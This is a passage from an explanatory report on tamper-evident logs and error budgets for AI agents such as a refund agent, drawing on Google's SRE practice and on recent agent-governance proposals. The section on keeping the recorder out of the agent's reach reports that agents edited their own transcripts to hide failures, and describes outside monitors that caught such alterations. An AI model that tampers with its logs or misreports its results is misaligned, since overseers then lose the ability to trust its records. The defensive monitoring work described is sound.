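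Entries added since the last deposit can still be altered without detection. Suppose the shop deposits a summary after every 100 events and an intruder takes over the recorder just after event 9,960. The last deposit covers events up to 9,900, so the intruder can delete or rewrite events 9,901 to 9,960, recompute their hashes, and still match every deposit made so far. Changing event 9,850 would produce a mismatch because a deposit already covers it. The exposed period before a takeover is therefore at most the interval between deposits. Entries written after the takeover are unreliable because the intruder controls what the recorder writes.

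Shorter intervals cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 deposits on a test network and estimated the price of recording 100,000 events, one per second, on the Ethereum blockchain and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Events per deposit | Exposed period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
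| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The prices depend on assumed fees and exchange rates, which can change quickly. The periods would also be much longer for a system that logs few events. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month with six tool calls each, a batch of 100 events takes about 12 hours to fill. The shop should make deposits at fixed time intervals instead. At the paper's prices, a deposit every ten minutes on the cheaper network would cost about $10 a month.

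### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

On an ordinary computer, the core of the operating system writes the audit trail, and the programs it monitors cannot normally change it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that an agent's own software usually writes its transcript to files that the agent's tools can modify. A refund agent with that access could change its log by mistake, on instructions from a hostile document, or to hide a failure, as some agents did in July 2026.

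A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found agents altering their own records in tests. It is unclear how common this is. A pilot for *Truthgate* found no tampering in 40 cases where models could edit their own transcripts. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%, which would be too high for a shop that relied on the transcripts to settle disputes.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write the log, in storage that accepts new entries but no changes. This protects the log from the agent's tools, but it would not have exposed the false records that Dai and colleagues got aider's own software to write. They argue for adding a second recorder outside that software.

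Their version logs all traffic between the agent's software and the model, and separately logs the programs that run and the files that change. In the strictest test, each run could reach the network only through the logging system, and the agent's software had no permission to write to the log. The researchers compared the two accounts of 84 runs using rules they had fixed in advance. They detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

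Careful reading was much less effective. On a different set of records, one AI model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Both had only the agent's own record, so they had nothing to check a convincing change against.

The recorder also has to capture more than the conversation with the model. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the transcript, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. But the log of programs had captured the failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

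Separation matters for the deposits as well. An agent that can use the deposit account's private key can deposit a false history under the shop's name, and one that can stop the recorder can act without leaving an entry. In the prototype, the flight recorder runs on the agent's machine. Like Aegis, the recorder misses any action that bypasses it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a version that runs the gateway to the tools inside a protected area of the processor, which could prove to outsiders that the gateway is running the published code.

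### Public ledger or independent log keeper

The shop could store its hashes with an independent company instead of on a blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public ledger when the two sides of a dispute have never agreed on someone to trust. Anyone with a record and its proof can check the record against the ledger, and the hashes stay there if the shop goes out of business.

The parties must still agree on which account belongs to the shop. Somebody has to keep the payloads, because a hash cannot restore a lost record, and somebody has to notice if the deposits stop, because an operator can delay them to gain time for changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the ledger against alternatives, such as a signed timestamp from an outside service. They accept that such a service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can choose an auditor in advance, and that storage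 which cannot be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits.

An independent log keeper can also restore deleted records if it holds full copies, which a ledger of hashes cannot do. Schneier and Kelsey observe that a machine with a fast, reliable connection can send each entry to a trusted machine as it is created. Most agents already need a constant connection to reach their model. If the shop copied every record to an outside keeper within a second, an intruder would have almost no time to change it first. The shop's model provider may already hold part of such a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own log exactly.

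The keeper might lose the records, leak them or side with the shop because the shop pays its fees. For a refund shop, those risks seem easier to manage than the gaps in a ledger of hashes, because the shop and its suppliers already have contracts in which they can name a keeper. A public ledger makes more sense when agents from unconnected companies deal with each other. Companies can also use both, with the keeper holding the records and the ledger holding hashes that would reveal tampering by the keeper.

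### Permanent records and personal data

A log that nobody can alter is a problem for a shop that has to delete personal data. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a customer can in some circumstances require a company to erase information about her. If the shop had written her name and messages to a public blockchain, it could not comply.

The usual reply is that only the hashes need to be permanent. The flight recorder puts a 32-byte summary of each batch on the blockchain and keeps the payloads in storage the shop controls. The shop can delete a payload without breaking the chain, because the chain depends on the payload's hash, not its text. If the customer has kept her own copy of the deleted record, an auditor can still check it against the hash.

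This works less well for the event records, which keep the time, the name of the tool and the payload's hash in readable form. Somebody who knows when the customer complained might be able to pick out her refund. If a payload contained only a customer number and an amount, somebody with the event record could also work them out by hashing every plausible combination until one matched. The shop can prevent this guessing by adding a long random value to each payload before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the payload.

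A deleted payload may also survive in an old backup. If the payloads are encrypted, the shop can make the backup copy unreadable by destroying its key. But the flight recorder derives all the payload keys in a batch from a single batch key, so a destroyed payload key can be recreated as long as the batch key exists. Destroying the batch key makes the other 99 payloads unreadable too, unless the shop re-encrypts them first. The batch keys are in turn derived from a master secret, and anyone who holds it can recreate them. An independent random key for each payload would avoid the problem, but the shop would have to store and protect many more keys.

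Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily somebody could link the remaining details to a person.

A shop could also delete an embarrassing payment and call it privacy compliance. Crosby and Wallach's design partly addresses this by having the log keeper and auditors agree on which events may be deleted, such as customer messages older than 90 days. The keeper can then prove that it deleted nothing else.

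## How Google sets and spends an error budget

An accurate count of failures is useful only if somebody acts on it. Google introduced error budgets so that its engineers would agree in advance when to stop changing an online service and focus on making it reliable. Others have since proposed using them for AI agents, but the rules come from services such as web search and email.

### The conflict between releases and stability

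At many software companies, developers write new features and a separate operations team keeps the service running. Managers tend to judge developers by how quickly they release features and operators by how rarely the service fails. These goals conflict because most outages follow a change to the service. The *Introduction* to Google's first book on site reliability engineering (2016) puts the share at roughly 70%.

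According to the same chapter, operators added reviews before each launch, sometimes with a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. To avoid these reviews, developers relabelled launches as "incremental updates" or divided products so that fewer features needed one. Most teams eventually reached an informal balance, but Google points out that this balance might reflect the engineers' negotiating skills more than users' interests.

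Ben Treynor Sloss, who joined Google in 2003, staffed his operations team with software engineers and called the approach site reliability engineering. With an error budget, these engineers no longer aim for zero outages. They share a limit on failures with the developers, who may release changes while some of the budget is left. When little is left, developers have their own reason to test more carefully, since another failure could delay their next launch.

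### Why Google rejected a target of 100%

Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million, where every request is worth the same. Raising its availability target from 99.9% to 99.99% would save at most 0.09% of requests, worth $900. If the improvement costs more than that, the company loses money. One such improvement can cost 100 times as much as the previous one.

Google measured typical failure rates of 0.01% to 1% for internet providers, so a user whose connection fails once in 1,000 requests can't tell whether a website fails once in 100,000. A target of 100% reliability would also rule out updates, because any update may cause a few failures.

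Treynor Sloss exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. He does not explain why, but either device can kill someone if it fails, and faster improvements would not make up for that.

The right target therefore depends on the product. Google might promise 99.9% availability to businesses that rely on its office software all day. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower target because the site was growing quickly and new features mattered more.

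### Choosing a measure and setting the objective

Google's second book, a workbook published in 2018, uses the example of a mobile phone game. The team first defines a good event as a request that the game's servers answer without reporting a server error. It counts these events at the load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among the servers, because those figures already exist and are closer to the player's experience than a server's own log.

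This measure counts a wrong answer as a success if the server reports no error. Google therefore suggests measuring the correctness of the game's league tables separately, which the team can do by feeding in data with known results.

Over four weeks, the game receives 3,663,253 requests and answers 3,557,865 of them successfully, or 97.123%. The team rounds this down to an objective of 97%, which permits 109,897 failures. But the game already has 105,388 failures, so the same performance would use 96% of the budget and leave almost nothing for a bad release. Google treats past performance only as a starting point for the objective, which the team should revise once it knows what players will tolerate.

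The product managers must then agree that the objective is good enough for users, the developers must agree to reduce risk when the budget runs out, and the operators must agree that they can meet the objective without burning out. If any group refuses, the three groups revise the measure or the objective.

An error budget also covers a set period. Google's first book describes quarterly budgets, while the workbook recommends a rolling window of the preceding four weeks. A rolling window still counts a recent large outage after a new month begins, when users still remember it, and using whole weeks means that every window contains the same number of weekends.

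### Working out what remains

With an objective of 99.9%, a service that receives one million requests in thirty days may fail 1,000 of them. Engineers often express the same budget as 43.2 minutes of complete outage, which is 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days. The two figures are equivalent only if requests arrive evenly. A complete outage at twice the average traffic uses up the 1,000 failures in 21.6 minutes. Google generally counts requests instead of minutes because its services run in many places and rarely fail everywhere at once.

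A budget also lets a team compare problems. In the game example, a faulty release causes 14,066 failures before the team reverses it, which is 13% of the four-week budget. A database failure that takes 20 hours to repair causes about 72,000, or 65%. But the company has had only one database failure in five years, compared with two or three faulty releases a year. Faulty releases therefore use 26 to 39% of a four-week budget each year, while database failures use an average of 13%, so the team should fix its release process first.

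### What happens when the budget runs out

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), included in the workbook, is a model policy for a game with daily releases. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the game is back within its objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and highest-priority problems, which engineers drop everything else to fix.

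The freeze applies whatever caused the failures. The cause determines whether developers must also work on reliability in the meantime:

| The team must work on reliability if | The team may keep developing features if |
|---|---|
| Its own code or procedures caused the overspending | A company-wide network problem caused the outage |
| A review finds a way to make the game less dependent on another service | Another team's service caused the outage, and that team has frozen its own releases |
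| Errors that should have counted were left out, and would have broken the objective | Errors counted against the budget although they affected no users |
| | Traffic outside the objective, such as a load test, used up the budget |

Google reports that its engineers disagree about whether to freeze releases after an outage that another team caused. Some see no reason to stop for a fault they didn't create, while others want a freeze because users have already had enough failures. Thurgood's policy is a compromise that lets developers keep writing features after such an outage but not release them.

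The team has some duties even before the budget runs out. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority task to address the root cause. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must make fixing it a top priority for the next quarter. The chief technology officer settles disputes over the budget calculation or the required response.

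Thurgood says the policy is not a punishment, but a freeze can last a long time. Suppose a single outage causes 1,200 failures when the budget is 1,000. The game stays over budget until the day of the outage drops out of the window, almost four weeks later, even if the team fixes the fault within an hour. A budget that resets each calendar month would end the freeze sooner after an outage on the 30th than after one on the 2nd.

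Partly for this reason, Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests that teams first agree to shift some working time from features to reliability. Teams can also slow their releases as the budget runs low. Someone must have the authority to enforce even these milder steps. Treynor Sloss acknowledges that developers might not accept a freeze unless their managers insist on it.

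Background errors further reduce the error budget available for risk. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, test an escalation policy on a hypothetical service that has a 99.9% objective and uses half its budget on background errors. Of its 1,000 permitted failures, only 500 are left for faulty releases and outages, equivalent to 21.6 minutes of complete outage a month.

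### How burn-rate alerts work

A policy that applies only once the budget has gone does not help engineers save it. They need an alert while there is still time to act. Google bases it on the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the rate the objective permits. With a 99.9% objective, an error rate of 1.44% is a burn rate of 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so

share of budget used = burn rate × hours ÷ 720.

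A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 ÷ 720 = 2% of the budget and, if sustained, would exhaust it in 50 hours. A burn rate of 6 for six hours uses 36 ÷ 720 = 5% and, if sustained, would exhaust it in five days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows why simpler alerts fail. An alert that fires whenever the error rate exceeds 0.1% over ten minutes could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its objective, because ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the budget. Averaging the error rate over 36 hours removes most of these false alarms, but the alert would keep firing for about 36 hours after a complete outage. An alert that required an hour of continuous errors would miss a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten, although each failure uses almost 12% of the budget.

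Google recommends combining a long window with one a twelfth as long. The alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used over the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page an engineer immediately |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page an engineer immediately |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Open a ticket for the next working day |
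| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

The long window filters out brief problems. If 10% of requests fail for one minute, the five-minute average reaches 2%, which is above the 1.44% threshold. But that minute uses only about 0.2% of the budget, and the one-hour average stays well below the threshold, so nobody is paged.

The short window stops the alert soon after the problem ends. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The five-minute average crosses the threshold within a minute, and the alert fires when the one-hour average crosses it after about six minutes. Once the errors stop, the one-hour average stays above the threshold for most of the next hour, but the five-minute average falls below it within five minutes and ends the alert.

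The table needs several rows because one threshold cannot catch both fast and slow failures. If a team set a single alert at a burn rate of 36, a steady rate of 35 would never trigger it and would use up the budget in under 21 hours. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes a monitoring product with the same thresholds for the one-hour and six-hour windows.

Alert thresholds have to suit the target. With a target of 90%, even a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so an alert set at 2% per hour could never fire. If the target is 99.999%, a complete outage uses up the monthly budget in 26 seconds, before an engineer could respond. Google handles such strict targets by releasing each change to a small share of users first. If a faulty change reaches only 1% of them, the same budget lasts about 43 minutes.

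### Harm that the average hides

An error budget counts all failed requests equally, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 10,000 players each send 100 requests over four weeks. The game meets its 99.9% objective if one request fails for each of 1,000 players, and also if every request fails for ten players.

Google suggests setting separate objectives for different customers or types of request, such as 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for others. Teams can also measure complete tasks, such as finding a product and buying it, or count how many customers receive the promised level of service. Figures for individual customers are erratic because a single failure in 20 requests lowers a customer's success rate to 95%. They are more useful for showing that many customers have a problem than for judging the service any one customer received.

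Separate objectives help less when failures of the same request differ in severity. In Google's example, a contacts service could fail to show some profile pictures, or it could show a user's private contacts to someone else, and both failures could produce the same number of errors. Google would fix the pictures while the service ran, but it would consider taking the service down to stop the leak, however much of the budget remained. Teams need a rule for severe failures that does not depend on the budget.

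Counting past failures also gives little warning of a rare, serious outage. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages that occur even though no single component has failed. Google is adopting methods from safety engineering to anticipate such outages. On its *Site Reliability Engineering* page, Google describes the new edition as "completely rewritten", so the company's current practice may differ from the rules it published in 2016 and 2018.

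### Services with few requests

A service that receives ten requests an hour handles 7,200 in 30 days. A 99.9% objective allows seven failures, and a single failure uses 13.9% of the budget. It also raises the hourly error rate to 10%, which triggers an immediate page. Google gives the burn rate in this example as 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100, which also matches Google's 13.9% figure.

The team may then have to freeze its releases purely by chance. Suppose the service's underlying failure rate is 0.07%, comfortably better than the objective, and failures are independent. It would still have eight or more failures in about one month out of seven. A service with the same underlying rate and a million requests a month would almost never exceed its budget.

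Google suggests several remedies, each with a drawback. Engineers can add artificial requests, but these hide the problem if they succeed while real requests fail. They can combine several small services into one budget, but then one service might fail completely without using much of the shared budget. They can make the software retry failed requests, which helps only when a delay does no harm. They can also lower the objective, which means accepting more failures, or lengthen the period, which means responding more slowly.

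If each request is valuable and nobody can retry it, Google suggests that investigating every failure may make more sense than relying on budget alerts. A budget alert would arrive too late to prevent the loss.

### Loosening the target

A team that wants to avoid a freeze can lower its objective, which Google explicitly allows when the team is having trouble launching features. The workbook's advice is more cautious. It recommends lowering the objective when a service misses its target but customers are still satisfied, and raising it when customers are unhappy even though the service meets its target.

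The workbook suggests comparing error budget losses with complaints to judge whether users are satisfied. In its example, customers filed only five support tickets on a day when the service lost 10% of its budget, and 40 on a day when it lost none. The measure may have counted failures that hardly mattered to users on the first day and missed failures that did matter on the second. Either mismatch is a reason to check the measure before changing the objective.

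The workbook also requires each objective to have named approvers, a written rationale and a review date. These make it easier to spot when an objective is changed for convenience, but don't prevent it. If the parties disagree about applying the policy after the budget runs out, Google tells them to go back to the approval stage, so they may renegotiate the rule just when it would block a launch. Applying any looser objective only from the next period would remove much of the temptation to change the rule to allow a launch.

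### Spending what is left

Treynor Sloss writes that a team would ideally spend its whole budget on the risks of launching features quickly. A critic could object that this exposes users to failures they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a team with 600 permitted failures left might skip tests it would normally run because it expects any resulting failures to stay within the budget.

Google's main reply is that users also benefit from new features. It adds that people can come to expect too much of a service that regularly beats its target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of Chubby, an internal service that other Google systems use to coordinate their work. Teams relied on it as though it would never fail, so Google scheduled outages, which exposed systems that could not cope without it.

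This argument is convincing for an internal service whose users are engineers who can build a backup, but weaker for customers who can do nothing to prepare. But a team does not have to spend its remaining budget. If a service easily meets its objective and customers are happy, the workbook also suggests moving engineers to services that need more help.

### Evidence that budgets change behaviour

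The evidence for error budgets comes mainly from people who use or promote them. Google reports that error budgets make developers police themselves, but its books contain no comparison of teams with and without them. The initial numbers may not be well founded either, since Google's slides for a 2015 conference recommended starting with a "reasonable but arbitrary metric and threshold".

*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a report by Google and the publisher O'Reilly, found that about 54% of survey respondents did not use service level objectives. Of those that did, 40% had used them for a year or less, and half rarely or never revised them. The report also describes two companies, Schlumberger and Evernote, that credit the method with better results. The survey measures how many companies use objectives, and the case studies can't separate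 the effect of a budget from that of other changes at the companies.

There was also little research outside Google in 2020. *Site Reliability Engineering* (ND, 2020) observed that objective measures for this kind of work came mostly from Google's own handbooks. It proposed a "soft" error budget that adjusts for the reliability of connected services, but lacked the data to test it.

A large company could get better evidence by introducing budgets to randomly chosen teams first. If those teams had fewer failures than the others without releasing changes more slowly, or released faster without more failures, the budgets probably caused the difference. The company would have to measure failures the same way for every team, since a team with a budget has a reason to count fewer of them.

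## Error budgets for AI agents

A web server can usually detect that it has failed to answer a request, so the failures that use up Google's error budgets are easy to count. A refund agent's software can detect that a payment went through, but somebody has to check whether the refund was right. Several authors have still proposed error budgets for agents, and one proposal would give an agent more or less freedom depending on how much of its budget remains.

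### The CASE framework

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, describe a scheme for governing the AI agents that large companies run. It adapts Google's formula to decisions:

B = (1 − SLO) × N,

where B is the error budget and N is the number of decisions the agents make over the period. Suppose the refund shop has grown, and its agent now decides 20,000 refund requests a month. With an objective of 99.5%, the budget is 100 errors. Invented actions, actions outside the agent's authorised scope, policy breaches and cost overruns all use up the budget, along with ordinary technical failures.

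When a budget runs out at Google, the team stops releasing changes. CASE instead changes how much the agent may do without approval:

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t)).

Here a(t) is the agent's autonomy at time t, and g can be any function that never reduces autonomy when more of the budget remains. The company widens the agent's scope while plenty of the budget remains, moves towards human review as the budget runs down, and stops widening the scope when none is left. The shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to $200 without approval while more than half the budget remains, lower the limit to $50 after that, and require approval for every refund once the budget is used up.

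Telukunta and colleagues do not specify g or define what counts as a decision. If the shop counted each of the six tool calls in a refund as a decision, 20,000 decisions would be only about 3,300 refunds. The budget would then allow up to 100 wrong refunds out of 3,300, or 3%, even though the nominal objective would still be 99.5%.

The rule could also lead the shop to repeatedly remove and restore the agent's autonomy. When employees approve every refund, they catch many of the agent's mistakes before any money moves, so the error count falls. If the shop then restores autonomy, the errors return because the agent has not improved. The shop can avoid this by counting the mistakes that employees catch and restoring autonomy only when the agent's proposals get better.

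*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable working on its own. CASE, by contrast, keeps the same objective however much autonomy the agent gains.

### Whether anyone has tested the rule

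The CASE paper classifies 62 public incidents, compares the features of 22 software tools, and scores 35 companies' deployments for maturity. None of these three studies tests the error budget. All 35 deployments scored at the lowest of five levels, while autonomy based on error budgets belongs to the highest. Some may still have used such budgets, because the researchers treated anything a company had not documented as absent, and a complete lack of controls on interacting agents was enough to put a deployment at the lowest level.

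Telukunta and colleagues also write that every principle in the framework corresponds to a mechanism they "have run, not only proposed", on the platforms of large companies. They may well have useful experience with the rule, but they give no error counts from before and after its adoption and don't compare it with a fixed approval limit, so readers can't tell whether it reduced mistakes.

### Two alternatives

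Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an "agentic autonomy budget" for coding agents. It limits each task by money, risk and human attention. The software would choose the plan p with the highest value of

E(V(p)) − λC(p) − μE(L(p)) − νH(p),

where E(V) is the expected value of the work, C its cost, E(L) the expected loss from failures and H the human attention it is expected to need. The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν, and the plan must also satisfy its security rules, policies and service level objectives.

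Suppose a shop handling refunds sets every weight to 1 and measures everything in dollars. An employee's check takes two minutes, costs $1 and cuts the chance of losing the payment from 0.5% to 0.1%. The check saves an average of 80 cents on a $200 refund and $2 on a $500 refund, so it is worthwhile only above $250. Under Bhati's rule, autonomy depends mainly on the stakes of each task, whereas under CASE it depends on how well the agents have performed recently. The shop could combine the two by lowering the dollar limit for unchecked refunds as errors accumulate.

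Bhati's budget for human attention also fills a gap in a simple version of the CASE rule. If the error budget runs out and employees have to approve all 20,000 refunds, reviewing them at two minutes each would take 667 hours a month, or about four full-time jobs. A shop without enough staff would have a long queue or people approving refunds without reading them. CASE requires companies to match their oversight capacity to what their agents do, but its formula for autonomy contains no term for that capacity. Bhati describes the autonomy budget as a proposal that still needs validation.

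Microsoft's *Agent SRE* is an open-source package, still in public preview, that tracks seven measures, including the share of tasks done correctly, the cost per task and compliance with policy. In one example with a 99.5% objective for correct tasks, it raises an alert when errors occur at twice the sustainable rate and pages somebody at ten times that rate. When the budget runs out, a "circuit breaker" can stop the agent. The package's 1,257 software tests check that the code works as designed, but they don't measure whether agents with budgets make fewer mistakes.

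### Errors that look like successes

The company using Agent SRE has to tell it whether each task succeeded. In the quick-start example, the programmer simply records a success. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent can return "success" with a wrong answer. The package supports AI judges that score the agent's output, but the error budget can be no more accurate than those judgements.

Ordinary service measures would not catch such an answer. An example objective in conference slides from Bloomberg (2025) counts a request as successful unless the server returns a server error code, so a $260 refund for the desk would count as successful.

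The agent's own warnings are not a reliable substitute for review. An agent, tool or checker flagged something wrong in only 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The shop therefore has to look for errors by reviewing decisions, including unflagged ones.

### Estimating how much of the budget has gone

If employees review a random sample of 400 of the month's 20,000 decisions and find four errors, the 1% error rate suggests about 200 errors in total, twice the budget. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of totals reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from roughly 55 to 510. The agent may have used anywhere from about half its budget to five times its budget, so it is not yet clear whether any remains.

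Larger samples narrow the range but take longer to review. The table assumes that each review takes five minutes and that employees keep finding errors in 1% of decisions.

| Decisions reviewed | Errors found | 95% interval for the month's total | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 55 to 510 | 33 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 104 to 348 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 143 to 272 | 333 |

Only with about 1,200 reviews could the shop be reasonably confident that the agent had overspent.

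The shop cannot always wait for that many reviews before deciding how much autonomy to give the agent. Suppose it cuts the agent's autonomy whenever employees find three or more errors in 400 decisions. An agent with a true error rate of 0.4%, which is within the objective, would lose autonomy in about 22% of months. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, twice what the objective permits, would keep its autonomy in about 24% of months. If the shop adjusted autonomy after every small change in the estimated error rate, it would often be responding to chance.

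If a random sample of n decisions contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The shop therefore needs about 600 reviews without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Telukunta and colleagues use this "rule of three" when estimating how rarely companies control interacting agents, but do not apply it to their error budget.

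Good agents will often fail such a test too. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the objective, would get through 600 reviews without an error only 55% of the time.

An automatic checker can help employees find errors faster. Suppose it checks all 20,000 decisions and flags 600, and employees confirm that 150 of those are wrong. The agent has exceeded its budget, however many errors are in the other 19,400 decisions. If employees confirm only 60, the shop still doesn't know whether the agent stayed within budget, because the checker may have missed more than 40 other errors. To support a claim that it missed no more than 40, employees would need to review about 1,450 unflagged decisions and find no errors.

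These calculations assume that employees recognise every error they see, so careless review would make the agent look more accurate than it is. Bhati proposes tracking a "verification tax", the cost of checking and rework divided by the cost of generating the work. He warns that a low figure may only mean people are skipping tests or approving work without reading it.

### Which events should count

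Wang and colleagues distinguish recovered task errors from safety failures. An agent that sends a badly formed request can notice the problem, correct it and still complete the task. Disclosing information without authorization is a safety failure regardless of the agent's final answer.

The desk refund was a recovered error, because the check rejected the first request and the customer received the correct amount. If the shop counted it against the error budget, a check that caught more errors would make the agent look worse. The shop can count rejected requests separately.

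A retry or a warning does not prove recovery. No response removed the mistaken state in any of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs. All of these runs failed, so they don't measure how often agents recover, but they show why the shop should confirm the result in the payment log before it classes an error as recovered. A refund that went to the wrong card and came back the next day should count against the budget, because the mistake had already taken effect.

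An agent may also pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as a success when the agent lacks the information it needs. That seems right, but an agent that handed over every case would then have a perfect score. The shop therefore needs a second limit, on handovers, such as 5% of requests or 1,000 a month. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, so a refund for the right amount would fail if the agent had guessed the amount.

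Cost overruns fit badly in the same budget, although CASE puts them there. They can still be serious. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent, and describes how a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan selected cases where overspending had occurred, so the catalogue does not show how common it is.

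But software can measure spending exactly and stop it at a fixed limit, while people may have to search for wrong refunds. If 60 runs each cost ten cents too much, the shop would lose only $6 but use up 60% of its error budget. Agent SRE has a separate cost guard, which seems better than counting overspending against the error budget. In one example, the guard limits spending to $2 per task and $100 per agent per day.

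### Equal counting, weights and separate budgets

Counting every wrong action equally ignores how serious each one was. One remedy is to weight them by severity. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. In their customer service tests of 15 models, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation, and severe violations were rare. An AI model rated the severity, so the ratings may contain errors.

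The shop could use the same weights in its error budget. Two invented months show what would happen:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 88 | 40 |
| Moderate errors | 2 | 5 |
| Severe errors | 0 | 5 |
| Equal count | 90 | 50 |
| Weighted count | 23 | 17.5 |

April looks better on both counts, even though five customers suffered severe errors. For April to look worse, a severe error would have to count more than eight times as much as a minor one. The shop could choose such weights, but with any fixed set, enough minor improvements can cancel out a severe failure. To avoid this, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard constraint.

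Separate budgets for each level of severity would handle the two months better. The shop might allow 90 minor errors, ten moderate ones and no severe ones, and April would exceed the limit on severe errors. CASE's formula has a single total, although its list of controls includes a dashboard that breaks down budget use by type of violation.

Random review gives little information about rare events. If 400 reviewed decisions contain no severe errors, the month could still include about 150. The shop can't rely on sampling to catch severe errors. It needs automated checks on every recorded action, such as whether each refund went to a card used for that order.

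### Actions with no budget

Some people would object to any error budget for severe failures. A shop that permits itself two privacy breaches a month may come to treat two as normal, and the customers whose details leak have not agreed to that. It would also be strange to let an agent break into a few outside websites each quarter because it had otherwise performed well. Microsoft's package accordingly gives 100% as its example target for policy compliance.

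A target of zero is reasonable for such actions, but staff can't use it to decide how to respond to a breach, because there is never any budget left to measure against. A month with one breach misses the target just as a month with 50 does. The shop still has to decide in advance who may stop the agent, which logs to preserve, whom to notify and what has to change before the agent restarts.

Agent SRE has part of such a response. In its example of releasing a new version of an agent, any policy violation triggers an automatic return to the old version. But Microsoft also counts every violation against the ordinary error budget, which treats a forbidden action like any other error the budget allows. A trigger this sensitive also needs a very accurate checker. If the checker wrongly flagged one decision in 10,000, the shop would reverse a harmless release about twice a month. The shop could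 instead pause only the affected type of action while an employee checks the alert.

Safety engineers set targets above zero even for terrible events. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers use this figure to design aircraft, and no airline treats it as an allowance for making changes faster. An agent's operator could set a similar design target, but could not show by reviewing decisions that the agent meets it. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the shop would need three million decisions without a failure, and its agent would take more than 12 years to make that many. Removing the agent's access to other customers' records would do more to prevent a leak.

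### Failures that arrive together

A model update can introduce the same mistake into thousands of decisions. Suppose that after an update, the agent misreads a common refund policy and gets 10% of decisions wrong. The shop handles about 667 decisions a day, so the agent would make about 67 errors a day and use up the month's error budget in a day and a half. If employees spread their 400 reviews over the month, they would check about 13 decisions on the first day and have a 25% chance of finding no errors.

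The CASE rule could make this worse. If the old model performed well, plenty of budget remains, so the new model starts with the widest autonomy when the shop knows least about it. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model or its tools change. The shop should therefore give each new version its own count and limited autonomy until employees have reviewed enough of its work.

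A gradual release helps only if it includes enough decisions. In Microsoft's example, the new version first runs for an hour without acting, then handles 5% of real requests for two hours and 25% for another four. At the shop's volume, it would decide only about 31 real requests before taking over completely. If the update had an error rate of 1%, twice the objective's limit, there would be about a 73% chance that all 31 decisions were correct. The shop could wait for 600 clean reviews instead, but at 5% of requests that would take at least 18 days.

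Errors can also cluster without an obvious cause. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. If these events are independent, the variance of the monthly counts around their trend should roughly equal their average. The ratio of variance to average was about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, 2 for Waymo and 3 for Pony AI.

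If a refund agent averaged 80 independent errors a month, it would exceed its budget of 100 in about 1% of months. If the variance of its monthly error count were three times the mean, it would exceed the budget in about 9% of months. The ratios for cars show only that independence is a risky assumption, because cars are very different from refund agents and leaving autonomous mode is not a crash.

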